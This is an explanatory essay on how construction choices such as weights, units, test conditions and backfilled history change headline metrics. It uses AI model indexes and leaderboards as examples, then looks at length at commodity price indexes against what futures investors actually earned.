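# When headline AI metrics measure something other than what readers assume

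## What a headline metric is and which choices make it

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models. By 9 September the two models were tied at 53, because Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the index's tests and upgraded another.

A headline metric is a single published number that people widely quote as a summary of something larger. The Intelligence Index is one, as are inflation rates and university rankings. In AI, the usual headline metrics are leaderboard ratings, percentages on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), intelligence indexes, estimates of the computation used to train a model, and counts of harmful incidents. Readers usually take the metric as a measure of a target quantity, such as how able a model is or how much harm AI does.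 But the metric also depends on construction choices, which are decisions about what to include, how to weight it or how to test it. These choices can change the number even when nothing in the world has changed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated reading of the metric, such as "the model with the higher index is more capable".

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. Socioeconomic status is a construct, for example, and looking up a person's income is one way to operationalise it. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Wallach and colleagues later distinguished four levels: the background concept, which is everything people mean by a term like "mathematical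 ability"; the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition; the instrument; and the measurements, which are all that most readers of a headline metric see.

### Noise, gaming and misreading

A metric can mislead because it is noisy, because someone has gamed it, or because people think it measures something it doesn't. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

Random error is the most familiar fault. Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, averaging enough measurements brings the result as close to h as needed. A number can also be too unstable to use. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience. A model that rates teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one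 year and 96 the next.

Gaming happens when the people being measured raise the number without improving what it stands for. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging a thousand profiles doesn't remove the exaggeration. AI developers can similarly inflate a model's score when test questions are public, by training the model on them. Artificial Analysis gave gaming as a reason when it doubled the share of its index based on private test sets to 40% in early September. In its 27 October version, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%.

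People can misread a metric even when its data is accurate and nobody has cheated. Some American health programmes offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, and the models that select those patients often use past care costs as a proxy for need. But patients with poor access to doctors run up lower bills for the same illness, and in one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black. More accurate cost data would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating cost as need.

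*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) divides measurement error only into random and systematic, which would put gaming and misreading in the same category. Separating them is useful in practice because hiding the test questions prevents much gaming but doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing.

### Eight choices

Anyone who creates a headline metric has to settle the following questions, openly or by default. Some apply even to a plain count, and others only to a composite index, which is one number made by normalising, weighting and averaging several scores.

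| Choice | What the maker decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Which items count at all | A cost-of-living figure without rent misses many tenants' largest bill |
| Unit | What counts as one | Counting late buses treats a full bus and an empty one alike; counting late passengers does not |
| Normalisation | How to bring different scales onto one | A teacher who grades on a curve gives the same answers a lower mark in a stronger class |
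| Weights | How much each item contributes | A course grade shifts when the final exam makes up 70% of it instead of 30% |
| Type of average | How to combine the items | Savings that rise 50% and then fall 50% have an average yearly return of zero, and end a quarter lower |
| Test conditions | Under what circumstances to measure | People are taller in shoes |
| Baseline or denominator | What to compare with or divide by | Flying compares better with driving per kilometre than per journey |
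| Revision of past values | Whether published figures may change later | A silver medallist becomes champion years afterwards, when officials disqualify the winner |

The unit can matter a lot even within one test. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives models office workflows that each have several objectives. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% when Artificial Analysis gives credit for each completed objective, and 41.6% when only a fully completed workflow counts. A workflow scores zero under either method if the model breaks a rule along the way. A reader who wants to know how often the model completes a whole workflow needs the lower figure.

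The benchmarks in an index and the weight given to each can determine which model leads. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own index, which uses a different set of benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. Artificial Analysis's index first had one of the two models ahead and later had them tied. On Epoch's separate score for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, so an index with more software tasks could plausibly have a different leader.

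Test conditions for a language model include the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which the model runs. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that which model ranks first on multiple-choice benchmarks depends on a configuration choice that testers rarely disclose. The models may still differ in capability, but the order of those with similar scores depends partly on the setup.

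The Economic Policy Uncertainty index, from economics, shows how these decisions combine. It tracks how much newspapers write about unsettled government policy, and Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, took it apart and rebuilt it. The original version counts articles that contain at least one word from each of three lists, about the economy, policy and uncertainty. The makers divide the number of such articles by the total number of articles in the same newspaper, divide that share by its usual variability for the paper, average across papers and rescale the result so that a chosen reference period averages 100. A reading of 150 therefore means that coverage, after the adjustment for each paper, was 50% above its average in the reference period, and doesn't measure the amount of uncertainty itself.

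Hartley then replaced the word lists with language models trained on the judgments of human readers. The best of them caught 82% of the articles that the human readers had marked, against 45% for the word lists. Hartley reproduced the known result that the original index is negatively correlated with stock returns in the same period, but the correlation disappeared with the new versions. It had come mostly from coverage with a negative tone. The correlation also shifted with the cut-off for including an article, since borderline articles about policy overlap with articles about war. The more accurate classifier had changed what the index measured, and its error rate alone would not have shown this.

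### A toy index

Take two models and two tests. Model A scores 90 on the first test and 40 on the second, and model B scores 60 and 66. With equal weights A gets 65 and B gets 63. Now give the first test 40% of the weight and the second 60%:

- Model A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60
- Model B: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 66 = 63.6

B now leads, though neither model has changed. A leads only when the first test carries more than about 46% of the weight, so lowering that test's weight from 50% by less than four percentage points is enough to erase A's lead.

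Other choices also reverse the order, even with equal weights. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, penalises uneven scores. Another option is to rescale the second test so that a raw score of 80, say the best any model has reached, counts as 100. This also helps B, because B is the stronger model on that test.

| Construction | Model A | Model B | Leader |
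|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean | 65 | 63 | A |
| Weights 40/60, arithmetic mean | 60 | 63.6 | B |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 60 | 62.9 | B |
| Equal weights, second test rescaled | 70 | 71.3 | B |

None of the four rows contains an error. The choice of average, for example, depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares a country that scores 0.5 on two indicators with one that scores 1.0 and 0.0. An arithmetic mean, as in the OECD's Better Life Index, gives both countries 0.5, while a geometric mean, as in the UN's Human Development Index, gives the second country zero.

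But if A had beaten B on both tests, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues used 17 methods to rank ten invented countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences arose mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles and with methods that derive their weights from the data. Choices about how to build a metric matter most when the contenders are close and good at different things, as is broadly true of the leading AI models.

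Real leaderboards behave much like the toy example. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. When they drew the benchmark weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

They also found weights hidden in the membership. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average counts much the same ability twice. To gauge how much separate information the six hold, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into independent directions, with σᵢ² as the size of direction *i*, and calculated

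ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

This "effective dimensionality" equals 1 when one direction carries all the variation and 6 when six directions share it equally. The leaderboard's value was 1.7. Sha and Zhao treat the figure as a screening tool for redundancy, not a literal count of abilities. It is also a reason not to be too sceptical of the average, because scores that move together so closely suggest that the average measures something broad about the models, even if it cannot show which model is best.

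### Validity belongs to a reading

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity applies to the meaning someone gives a score, and to any action they base on it, rather than to the test itself. This is because a score depends on who took the test and in what setting as well as on the questions. Messick applied the argument to social indicators such as the school dropout rate as well as to exams, so it extends naturally to AI benchmarks, indexes and counts.

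In the toy index, "Model A averaged 65 on these two tests" is true by arithmetic. "Model A would average about 65 on new questions of the same kind" requires further assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this inference: the test questions are independent of the model, so it has not trained on them; they are drawn independently from one population of questions; and there are enough of them. "Model A is more capable than model B" also assumes that the two tests cover what the reader means by capability, in roughly the right proportions. The 40/60 weighting shows how much those proportions matter.

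Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a procedure from educational testing. An analyst states the intended inference, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Messick's two general threats to validity are a good place to start. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it may also measure something extraneous, as a science exam does when its wording is too hard for pupils who know the science but read poorly.

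Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, treated validity as a property of the test rather than of how people interpret its scores. They held that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to establish it.

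The causal test is hard to apply to many headline metrics. It works for a thermometer because temperature exists and moves the mercury, but a composite index may have no such attribute causing its score. In what da Silva Vieira and colleagues call a formative index, the components define the thing measured, so removing one changes what is measured. If "intelligence" on an index means whatever a publisher's current tests add up to, no separate quantity causes the score, and one can only ask which claims the sum supports.

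Validity also comes in degrees, as Jacobs and Wallach stress. *The Benchmark Trap* therefore seems too sweeping when it concludes that a lack of evidence for validity leaves many benchmarks "largely useless". A percentage that is a poor measure of general ability may still be a good measure of performance on one kind of task.

Drawing on earlier work on validity, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that the person who produces a number is often not the person who makes the claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence. But publishers also invite broad readings. On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis calls its index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" and adds that it has limitations and may not suit every use. A newspaper that prints the ranking is likely to repeat the description and leave out the caveats.

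Claims about intelligence are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of a model's true ability against which to compare the index. Commodity indexes, which track the prices of goods such as oil, wheat and copper, are easier to check. They also depend on choices about what to include and how to weight and average it, and readers assume they show what an investor in commodities would have earned. Anyone with the prices of the contracts and the interest on the cash can calculate those earnings, and over several decades they have diverged widely from the index.

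## Commodity price indexes and what investors earned

Few people who invest in oil or wheat want to store it, so most of them trade futures contracts instead. The buyer of a futures contract agrees now on the price of a commodity to be delivered in a specified later month. The buyer initially puts down only a deposit, and each day the exchange credits or charges the buyer's account as the contract's price changes. Someone who buys a contract at 100 and sells the same contract at 103 gains 3.

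The buyer doesn't pay for the commodity until delivery, so they can invest most of the money until then. A cautious investor sets aside cash, called collateral, equal to the full value of the contracts and keeps it in US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government that pay interest.

Contracts also expire, so an investor who wants to stay in the market without receiving physical wheat has to sell each contract before delivery and buy a later one, which traders call rolling. The S&P GSCI, formerly the Goldman Sachs Commodity Index, rolls 20% of its position on each of the fifth through ninth business days of the month, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P GSCI Methodology* (2023).

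The old and new contracts rarely cost the same. The market is in contango when the later contract is more expensive and in backwardation when it is cheaper. Contango is normal for goods that are plentiful and cost money to store.

### Three versions of one index

A commodity index usually comes in three versions:

- The price index, also called the spot index, follows the price of whichever contract is nearest to delivery.
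- The excess return index records the gain or loss on futures that an investor holds and rolls.
- The total return index adds the interest on the collateral.

Suppose an investor has $10,500 in collateral and holds 105 units of a contract that is about to expire and trades at $100. The next contract trades at $105. The investor sells the 105 old units and buys 100 new ones. Both positions are worth $10,500, so the switch itself doesn't change the investor's wealth. A month later, the new contract is the nearest to expiry, and its price has fallen to $100.

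The price index is still at 100, but the investor has lost $5 on each of 100 units, which is $500, or 4.8%. If the Treasury bills paid 0.3% that month, the total return is about −4.5%. If the second contract had cost $95 at the roll, the investor would have gained 5.3% on the futures, and the price index would still have been flat. The index compares the prices of two different contracts, while an investor's result depends on the change in one contract's price while the investor holds it.

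Goldman Sachs, which created the GSCI, says in *Components, Weights, Index Levels and Construction* that the spot index tracks prices, "not returns available to investors", and warns against adding Treasury bill interest to it to get the total return. Even adding the interest to the excess return only approximates the total return over longer periods, because an investor puts the interest into more futures and moves gains on the futures into more Treasury bills.

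The gap between the excess return and total return versions depends mainly on interest rates. In 2021, when Treasury bills paid almost nothing, the GSCI had an excess return of 40.29% and a total return of 40.35%, according to the financial data site YCharts. In 2025 the figures were 2.76% and 7.12%, so most of that year's total return was interest on cash. The headline "commodities returned 7%" would have given the investment's return correctly but misled readers about how much of it came from commodities.

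### The Dow Jones index of 1933

On 3 October 1933 Dow Jones, the financial news company, announced an index of 11 commodities: wheat, corn, oats, rye, cotton, coffee, sugar, cocoa, rubber, hides and silk. It calculated the index hourly and published it on its news ticker. For *The First Commodity Futures Index of 1933*, Bhardwaj, Janardanan and Rouwenhorst (2020) collected the monthly values by hand from the Wall Street Journal and worked out what an investor in the same commodities could have earned up to November 1998.

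For each of 11 commodities, Dow Jones averaged the prices of two contracts with different delivery dates, adjusting the mix daily so that delivery was always five months away on average. It then combined the 11 averages into an index, with the largest weights on cotton and wheat. The index tracked price levels consistently, but its growth was not the return on any investment. A contract five months from delivery in January is four months from delivery in February. By then the index had shifted towards later contracts, while an investor had gained or lost on the contracts they held in January. The index also left out the interest that an investor's cash would have earned.

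Bhardwaj and colleagues couldn't rebuild an investable version exactly, because the records they had didn't include Dow Jones's daily weights. They first built a simplified price index that used only the nearest contract for each commodity. They started with the official 1933 weights, let them drift with prices, and reset them when Dow Jones changed the membership in 1950 and 1982. This simplified index stayed close to the published one over the whole period, so the five-month rule can't have mattered much in the long run.

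Then they replaced the price changes with the returns on rolled futures, using the same weights. For each commodity the return in month *t* was

R = [F(t, T) − F(t−1, T)] / F(t−1, T)

where F(t, T) is the price at the end of month *t* of a contract for delivery at date T. T is the same in every term, so the formula always follows one contract and never compares an old contract with its replacement. Finally they added Treasury bill interest.

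The published index rose by an average of 3.7% a year. The investable version earned 8.5% a year, of which 4.5% came from futures and the rest from interest. Someone who read the price index as the return on commodities would therefore have missed more than half of that return. Interest accounts for about 4 of the 4.8 percentage points between the two figures, and the futures returned less than one point more than the price index. The 4.5% is a simple average of returns. The compound rate for the futures was 3.7%, which matches the growth of the price index only by coincidence.

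Economists call the average return on futures a risk premium because it may be a reward for bearing the risk that prices fall. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a t-statistic of 2.8 for this premium, so a result this large would be rare if the true premium were zero.

Trading in silk futures stopped soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Dow Jones expected it to resume after the war, so it kept silk in its commodity index at the last quoted price. But nylon took over much of silk's market, and the futures never came back. For more than eight years, until cottonseed oil and wool replaced silk in 1950, part of the index was based on a price at which nobody could trade.

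Other markets closed too. The US government had corn trading suspended in June 1943, and by the following spring only four of the 11 commodities were trading. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume Dow Jones treated the closed markets as it had treated silk, but found no record of it. Their own investable version earned nothing on futures in a closed market, so it was only partly invested in futures during the war and again in the 1970s, when several old contracts stopped trading. Commodities that still traded rose strongly in both periods. If investors had moved their money into the open markets each time, the futures return would have been 5.4% a year instead of 4.5%.

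Bhardwaj and colleagues do not say which figure is better. The higher one applies to an investor who reacted promptly to every closure, and the lower one to an investor who kept the original plan and waited. The higher figure also has some survivorship bias, because it measures commodities by the markets that stayed open.

Both figures show what a rule would have earned on paper, before fees or trading costs, not what any investor earned. The paper discloses that Bhardwaj and Janardanan worked for SummerHaven Investment Management. The firm invests in commodity futures, so it benefits if clients believe that futures pay a premium. The paper's main advantage over most studies of this kind is that Dow Jones chose the commodities at the time, without knowing which would do well.

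The price index was still useful for some purposes. Its monthly changes had a correlation of 0.90 with the returns of the investable version, and over yearly periods both had a correlation of 0.35 with inflation. Readers could rely on it to tell whether commodities had a good or bad month, but would have been badly wrong if they used it to estimate how much money an investor had made since 1933.

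### Rising prices and losing funds

After 2004 the mistake went the other way. Commodity prices rose, and people who had invested in commodity indexes lost money.

Erb and Harvey (2016), in *Conquering Misperceptions about Commodity Futures Investing*, traced the losses to what they call the income return. This combines the collateral return, which is the interest on the cash, with the roll return, which is the rest of the difference between the total return and the change in the price index. LeCompte, in *Updated Perspectives on Commodity Futures Investing*, summarises their yearly averages for the GSCI:

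| Period | Price return | Income return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2004 | 3.2% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| 2005–June 2015 | 3.4% | −8.0% | −4.6% |

The August 2015 draft of Erb and Harvey's *Conquering Misperceptions About Commodity Futures Investing* confirms the first row. A passage from the paper in Quantpedia's *Analysis of Commodity Futures Returns Over the Last Decade* confirms the total and income returns in the second row, and the price return is the total return minus the income return. Over ten and a half years, a price return of 3.4% a year turns 100 into about 142, while a total return of −4.6% a year turns it into about 61. The −8.0% income return includes some interest from Treasury bills, so the roll return alone must have been even lower.

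The first row needs some caution because the GSCI began only in 1991 and its earlier values were backfilled. The second row covers years when the index was live and investors had large sums tracking it.

Main, Irwin and colleagues (2013), in *How Could We Have Been So Wrong?*, looked at funds that people could buy. The United States Oil Fund, which holds the nearest oil futures and rolls them monthly, started in April 2006 at $68.02 a share, when oil cost $68.31 a barrel. By the end of 2012 oil had risen 34%, to $91.51, but a share in the fund had fallen 51%, to $33.37. A fund that followed the whole GSCI lost 38% between 2008 and 2012 while the price index rose 6%. Of the 25 largest futures-based commodity funds in May 2013, only two had made money over five years.

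Erb and Harvey name three misperceptions behind the disappointment. The first is that commodity futures are a bet on commodity prices. In ten-year returns on the GSCI for every starting point from 1970 on, they found that total return had a correlation of −0.07 with price return and 0.73 with income return. According to Cambridge Associates' *Investment Publications Highlights* (2016), knowing the next ten years of price returns in advance would have explained 0% of the variation in total returns, while knowing the income returns would have explained 54%.

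The second misperception is that commodity prices protect investors against inflation. Over ten-year periods, the GSCI's total return tended to be higher when inflation was higher, with a correlation of 0.55, but its price return had a correlation of −0.26 with inflation. Any protection came from the income return. More recent figures from S&P Global, which publishes the index, are also for the total return, which averaged 33.4% over 12 months in the third of the sample with the highest inflation. That sample has only 109 monthly observations of overlapping one-year periods, so a single burst of inflation could account for much of the result.

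The third misperception is that commodity markets are large enough for everyone. According to Cambridge Associates, Erb and Harvey estimated commodity investments at about $240 billion in October 2015, or 0.22% of the combined value of the world's stocks, bonds and commodity investments. If all investors tried to put 5% of their money into commodities, there might not be enough for them to buy. The 2015 draft also included the point about prices, but its other two misperceptions were that commodity futures are an asset class and that they deliver returns like those of shares.

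The ten-year correlations are less precise than they look. As LeCompte points out, 45 years contain only about four and a half separate decades, and the overlapping periods reuse the same months many times. The 0.90 correlation for the Dow Jones index is for single months, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the ten-year figures. Price changes dominate short-term results, but over ten years many of them cancel out, while the slower-moving income return can add up.

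The losses didn't last either. YCharts puts the GSCI's total return at 6.08% a year for the ten years to the end of 2025, well above the 2005–2015 figure but well below the 1970–2004 average.

### The dispute over roll yield

Many people in the investment industry attribute the missing money to the roll itself. Every month in a contango market, the fund sells a cheaper contract and buys a more expensive one, which looks like a guaranteed loss. Main and colleagues quote a 2010 Bloomberg Businessweek article saying that funds "lose money for their investors" when they buy the more expensive contracts. The 2015 draft by Erb and Harvey similarly defines the roll return as the profit or loss "you make from rolling into a new contract". Till, in *The Tortoise versus the Hare*, gives the optimistic version, that investors could expect to profit from the roll yield in some markets even when prices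 fell.

Contango was common. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Identifying Return Opportunities Amid A Demand-Driven World Economy* (2013) classifies every month from January 2005 to December 2007 as contango.

But in the worked example, the investor lost nothing on the day of the roll, because they swapped $10,500 of one contract for $10,500 of a more expensive one. They lost the $500 over the following month, as the second contract fell from 105 to 100.

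Main and colleagues make the argument general with a standard model of futures prices. Let P be the price for immediate delivery and C the cost of carrying the commodity for one period. C consists of interest plus storage, minus whatever benefit there is in having stocks at hand. A contract for delivery in *m* periods then costs

F(m) = P × e^(mC)

If it cost more, traders could buy the commodity, store it and sell the contract at a sure profit. Let U be the part of the next change in P that the carrying cost did not already account for, including surprises and any risk premium. In logarithms, the results over one period are:

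- Change in the spot price: C + U
- Return on the futures contract: U + (m − 1)ΔC
- Difference between them: C − (m − 1)ΔC

ΔC is the change in the carrying cost during the period. C itself is part of the change in the spot price but not part of the futures return. So if the carrying cost is steady, someone who holds futures gains or loses only U, no matter how steep the contango is.

In the worked example, the market had priced in a rise from 100 to 105. If that rise had happened, the price index would have gained 5% and the investor would have made nothing. The price stayed at 100, so the investor lost the difference. On this account, the price index is not a fair benchmark, because an investor could earn its growth only by buying the commodity and storing it for free.

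Main and colleagues applied the model to four commodities from April 2006 to December 2012. These are their yearly averages, with small differences due to rounding:

| Commodity | Change in spot price | Futures return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 4.6% | −6.6% | 11.2 points |
| Corn | 15.9% | 6.6% | 9.3 points |
| Gold | 15.5% | 14.3% | 1.1 points |
| Natural gas | −10.2% | −49.5% | 39.4 points |

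All four had positive carrying costs on average (contango), yet corn and gold futures made money. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rolling in contango is itself a loss. The table is weaker evidence that storage explains the gap, because Main and colleagues inferred both the carrying cost and the spot price from the two nearest futures prices instead of using actual storage bills. The gap therefore had to match the carrying cost and its changes.

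Bessembinder reached the same conclusion about cash flows in *The "Roll Yield" Myth* (2018). *Debunking the "Roll Yield" Myth in Futures Markets (Summary)* (Patel, 2018) describes an example that follows an oil investor through September 2007. The whole gain came from price changes in individual contracts while the investor held them, and the roll moved no money into or out of the account. The word "yield" makes people think of a dividend or an interest payment. Bessembinder suggests "term structure effect" as a better name, since the term structure (the pattern of prices across delivery dates) determines the size of the gap.

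The evidence is mixed on whether the slope of futures prices helps to predict returns. Peterson (2015), in *Contango and Backwardation as Predictors of Commodity Price Direction*, tested whether contango predicted losses over the next month and backwardation predicted gains, using the GSCI and its 24 commodities from 2007 to 2013. The slope did significantly better than chance in only six of the 25 cases. For petrol, buying only in backwardation would have made a total of $3.04 a gallon, compared with $6.70 for buying only in contango. Bessembinder found that the slope had some predictive power for oil futures between 1990 and 2013, but it explained just 0.2% of the variation in daily gains.

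Daily and monthly tests can miss an effect that matters over longer periods, though, because large price swings can hide a small, steady difference. Hu and Peterson (2014) list several earlier studies that found a strong relationship between the slope and returns. *An Update on Empirical Relationships in the Commodity Futures Markets* (Till, 2014) defends the roll yield in a more limited role, as a predictor over sufficiently long periods. Main and colleagues also allow that the slope may signal a changing risk premium, but they reject the claim that it produces the return mechanically.

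The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that a price index can differ greatly from an investor's return and that the gap is related to the slope of futures prices, and they would calculate the same total return from the same contracts. Some industry writers have dropped the claim about rolling. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Deconstructing Futures Returns* (2014) defines roll yield as the gap between futures and spot returns but denies that rolling causes it. Under that definition, Erb and Harvey's table correctly describes where the total return differed from the price return, but it doesn't show that funds could have avoided the losses by rolling differently.

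### Why returns fell after 2004

If rolling didn't cause the losses, one suggested reason the GSCI did so much worse than before is that too much money entered the futures markets. These markets work partly as insurance, in which producers pay others to take on the risk of falling prices, and more competition to provide that insurance lowers its price. Quantpedia reprints Erb and Harvey's account of this view, which they attribute to Norrish (2015).

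Bhardwaj, Gorton and Rouwenhorst (2015) dispute that the premium fell. In *Facts and Fantasies about Commodity Futures Ten Years Later*, they found no significant difference between the average premium before and after 2004. Norrish objects that their result comes from a hypothetical portfolio that most investors could not have held.

Main and colleagues' data help to explain why both sides can cite real figures. Across 20 commodities, weighted equally, the average premium was −0.7% a year in 1990–2004 and 2.7% in 2005–2012, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Between the same periods, the estimate for crude oil fell from 11.6% to −4.8%, and for natural gas from −6.5% to −46.2%, though these estimates are also very noisy. The GSCI weights commodities by world production, which gives energy a large share, while the hypothetical portfolio gives oil the same weight as any other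 commodity.

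## How membership, weights and backfilled history changed commodity returns

Two commodity indexes can have very different returns even when both include interest on the collateral. In *The Strategic and Tactical Value of Commodity Futures*, Erb and Harvey (2006) compared the three most widely used commodity indexes from January 1991 to May 2004. The publishers meant each index to represent the whole commodity futures market.

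| Index | Total return per year | Volatility | Energy share, May 2004 | Basis of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCI | 6.81% | 17.5% | 72% | World production |
| Dow Jones-AIG | 7.83% | 11.7% | 37% | Mainly how easily the contracts trade |
| CRB | 3.64% | 8.3% | 18% | Equal |

Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly returns. Over the whole period, $100 would have grown to roughly $240 in the GSCI, $275 in the Dow Jones-AIG index and $160 in the CRB. Treasury bills paid 4.14% a year, so someone who judged by the CRB would have concluded that commodities did worse than cash.

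Much of the difference comes from energy. Between December 1982 and May 2004, energy futures had an excess return of 7.06% a year, while the rest of the GSCI lost 0.12% a year. The GSCI's monthly returns had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its energy part, so the headline "commodities rose" often meant that oil and fuel rose. Individual commodities moved mostly independently, with an average correlation of only 0.09 among 12 that traded throughout those years. But the energy share can't explain all of the difference, because the Dow Jones-AIG index had about half as much energy as the GSCI and still returned more.

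None of the three sets of weights is the correct one. For a stock index, the obvious choice is to weight each company by the total value of its shares, which shows what all shareholders together earned. The total market value of commodity futures is always zero, because every contract has a buyer and a seller whose positions cancel out, so the publisher has to find another basis. Weighting by production gives a large weight to oil and cattle. Weighting by ease of trading favours commodities that store well, such as gold, which made up 1.9% of the GSCI and 5.3% of the Dow Jones-AIG index. Erb and Harvey conclude that commodity indexes are best thought of as portfolio strategies.

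Equal weighting is an investment strategy rather than a neutral choice. From December 1970 to May 2004, the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of American shares, returned 11.4% a year with market-value weights and 20.3% with equal weights and monthly rebalancing. Small companies made up 72% of the members but only 12% of the market's value, so the equally weighted version was mostly invested in small companies.

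### What the average commodity earned

The best-known evidence that commodities return as much as shares comes from an equally weighted portfolio. In *Facts and Fantasies about Commodity Futures*, Gorton and Rouwenhorst (2004) included every available commodity future and rebalanced to equal weights every month. They started with nine commodities in 1959 and ended with 36. The portfolio's excess return was about 4.5% a year, close to that of American shares.

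Erb and Harvey then looked at the 36 commodities individually. Half had positive compound excess returns and half had negative ones, with a mean of −0.51% a year and a median of 0.03%. It seems odd that a portfolio could earn 4.5% a year when its typical member earned almost nothing.

As an extreme example, suppose an investor puts $50 into each of two assets. Asset A doubles in the first period and halves in the second, while asset B halves and then doubles.

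| | Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A, left alone | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| Asset B, left alone | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Both, left alone | $100 | $125 | $100 |
| Both, rebalanced after one period | $100 | $125 | $156.25 |

Each asset ends where it began. The investor who rebalances sells $37.50 of A after the first period and buys B with the money, so each holding is worth $62.50. A then halves and B doubles, and the portfolio gains 25% again.

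The general rule depends on the difference between two kinds of average. Asset A's simple average return is 25% per period, halfway between +100% and −50%, but its compound return is zero. If r is the simple average, σ the volatility and g the compound return, then approximately

g ≈ r − σ²/2

so larger swings reduce the compound return. A portfolio that an investor keeps at fixed weights has a simple average return equal to the weighted average of its members' simple averages. Its volatility is usually lower than theirs, because some members rise while others fall. It therefore loses less to the σ²/2 term, and its compound return exceeds the average of theirs by about

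½ × (average σ² of the members − σ² of the portfolio)

Economists call this difference the diversification return. Erb and Harvey use the formula ½(1 − 1/K)σ²(1 − ρ) for K equally weighted assets with volatility σ and average correlation ρ. With 30 commodities, a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 3.9% a year, which is most of the 4.5%.

The 12 commodities that traded from December 1982 to May 2004 allow a cleaner comparison because the membership never changed. Measured by simple averages, the average commodity and the equally weighted portfolio both had an excess return of 1.51% a year. When returns are compounded, the portfolio still gained 1.01% a year, but the average commodity lost 1.71%.

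In the larger study, the mean of −0.51% also depends on which commodities are included, and it counts each one equally however long it traded. Electricity futures lost 55.65% a year, and the mean for the other 35 commodities is about +1.1%. The median is a better guide here, and it still leaves a gap of more than four percentage points.

### Whether rebalancing pays

Erb and Harvey called the effect "turning water into wine" and attributed it to lower variance, which they said investors could capture by rebalancing. Willenbrock (2011), in *Diversification Return, Portfolio Rebalancing, and the Commodity Return Puzzle*, argued that the extra return comes from selling what has risen and buying what has fallen, and that lower variance alone isn't enough to produce it. If two assets end where they began, an investor who holds both without trading gains nothing, even though the portfolio fluctuated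 less than either asset.

In a reply to Erb and Harvey, Gorton and Rouwenhorst, in *A Note on Erb and Harvey (2005)*, called diversification return a mathematical property of geometric averages and denied that rebalancing causes it. They also reported that their portfolio would have earned more with less frequent rebalancing. In their ten-year update of the original study, Bhardwaj and colleagues published compound total returns for 1959–2004:

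| Rebalancing | Futures index | Spot price index |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 10.45% | 7.59% |
| Yearly | 11.77% | 6.65% |
| Never | 10.81% | 3.53% |

Monthly rebalancing slightly reduced the return on futures. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that futures which had just risen tended to keep rising, so the monthly trades sold them too early. But the spot index grew more than twice as fast with monthly rebalancing as with none. Spot prices of many commodities rise and fall predictably with the seasons, so an index that shifts weight into commodities whose prices have fallen gains when those prices recover. Futures prices already allow for these seasonal changes.

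Even if rebalancing produced most of the 4.5%, the portfolio did just as well without it. Willenbrock attributes this to a different effect, in which the winners become a larger share of a portfolio that nobody rebalances. For example, if one asset gains 10% a year and another loses 10%, a portfolio that starts with half in each gains 47% over ten years, and the winner ends up as 88% of it. The returns on individual commodities differed widely, so a few big winners could lift the whole portfolio, but the investor would have ended up with much less balanced holdings.

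Chambers and Zdanowicz (2014), in *The Limitations of Diversification Return*, make the more basic criticism that rebalancing doesn't raise an investor's expected final wealth unless prices tend to reverse. Suppose a coin toss now decides, in each period of the earlier example, which asset doubles and which halves. An investor who rebalances still has $156.25 after two periods, however the coin lands. One who doesn't has $100 if each asset doubles once, but $212.50 if the same asset doubles twice. These two outcomes are equally likely, so their average is also $156.25.

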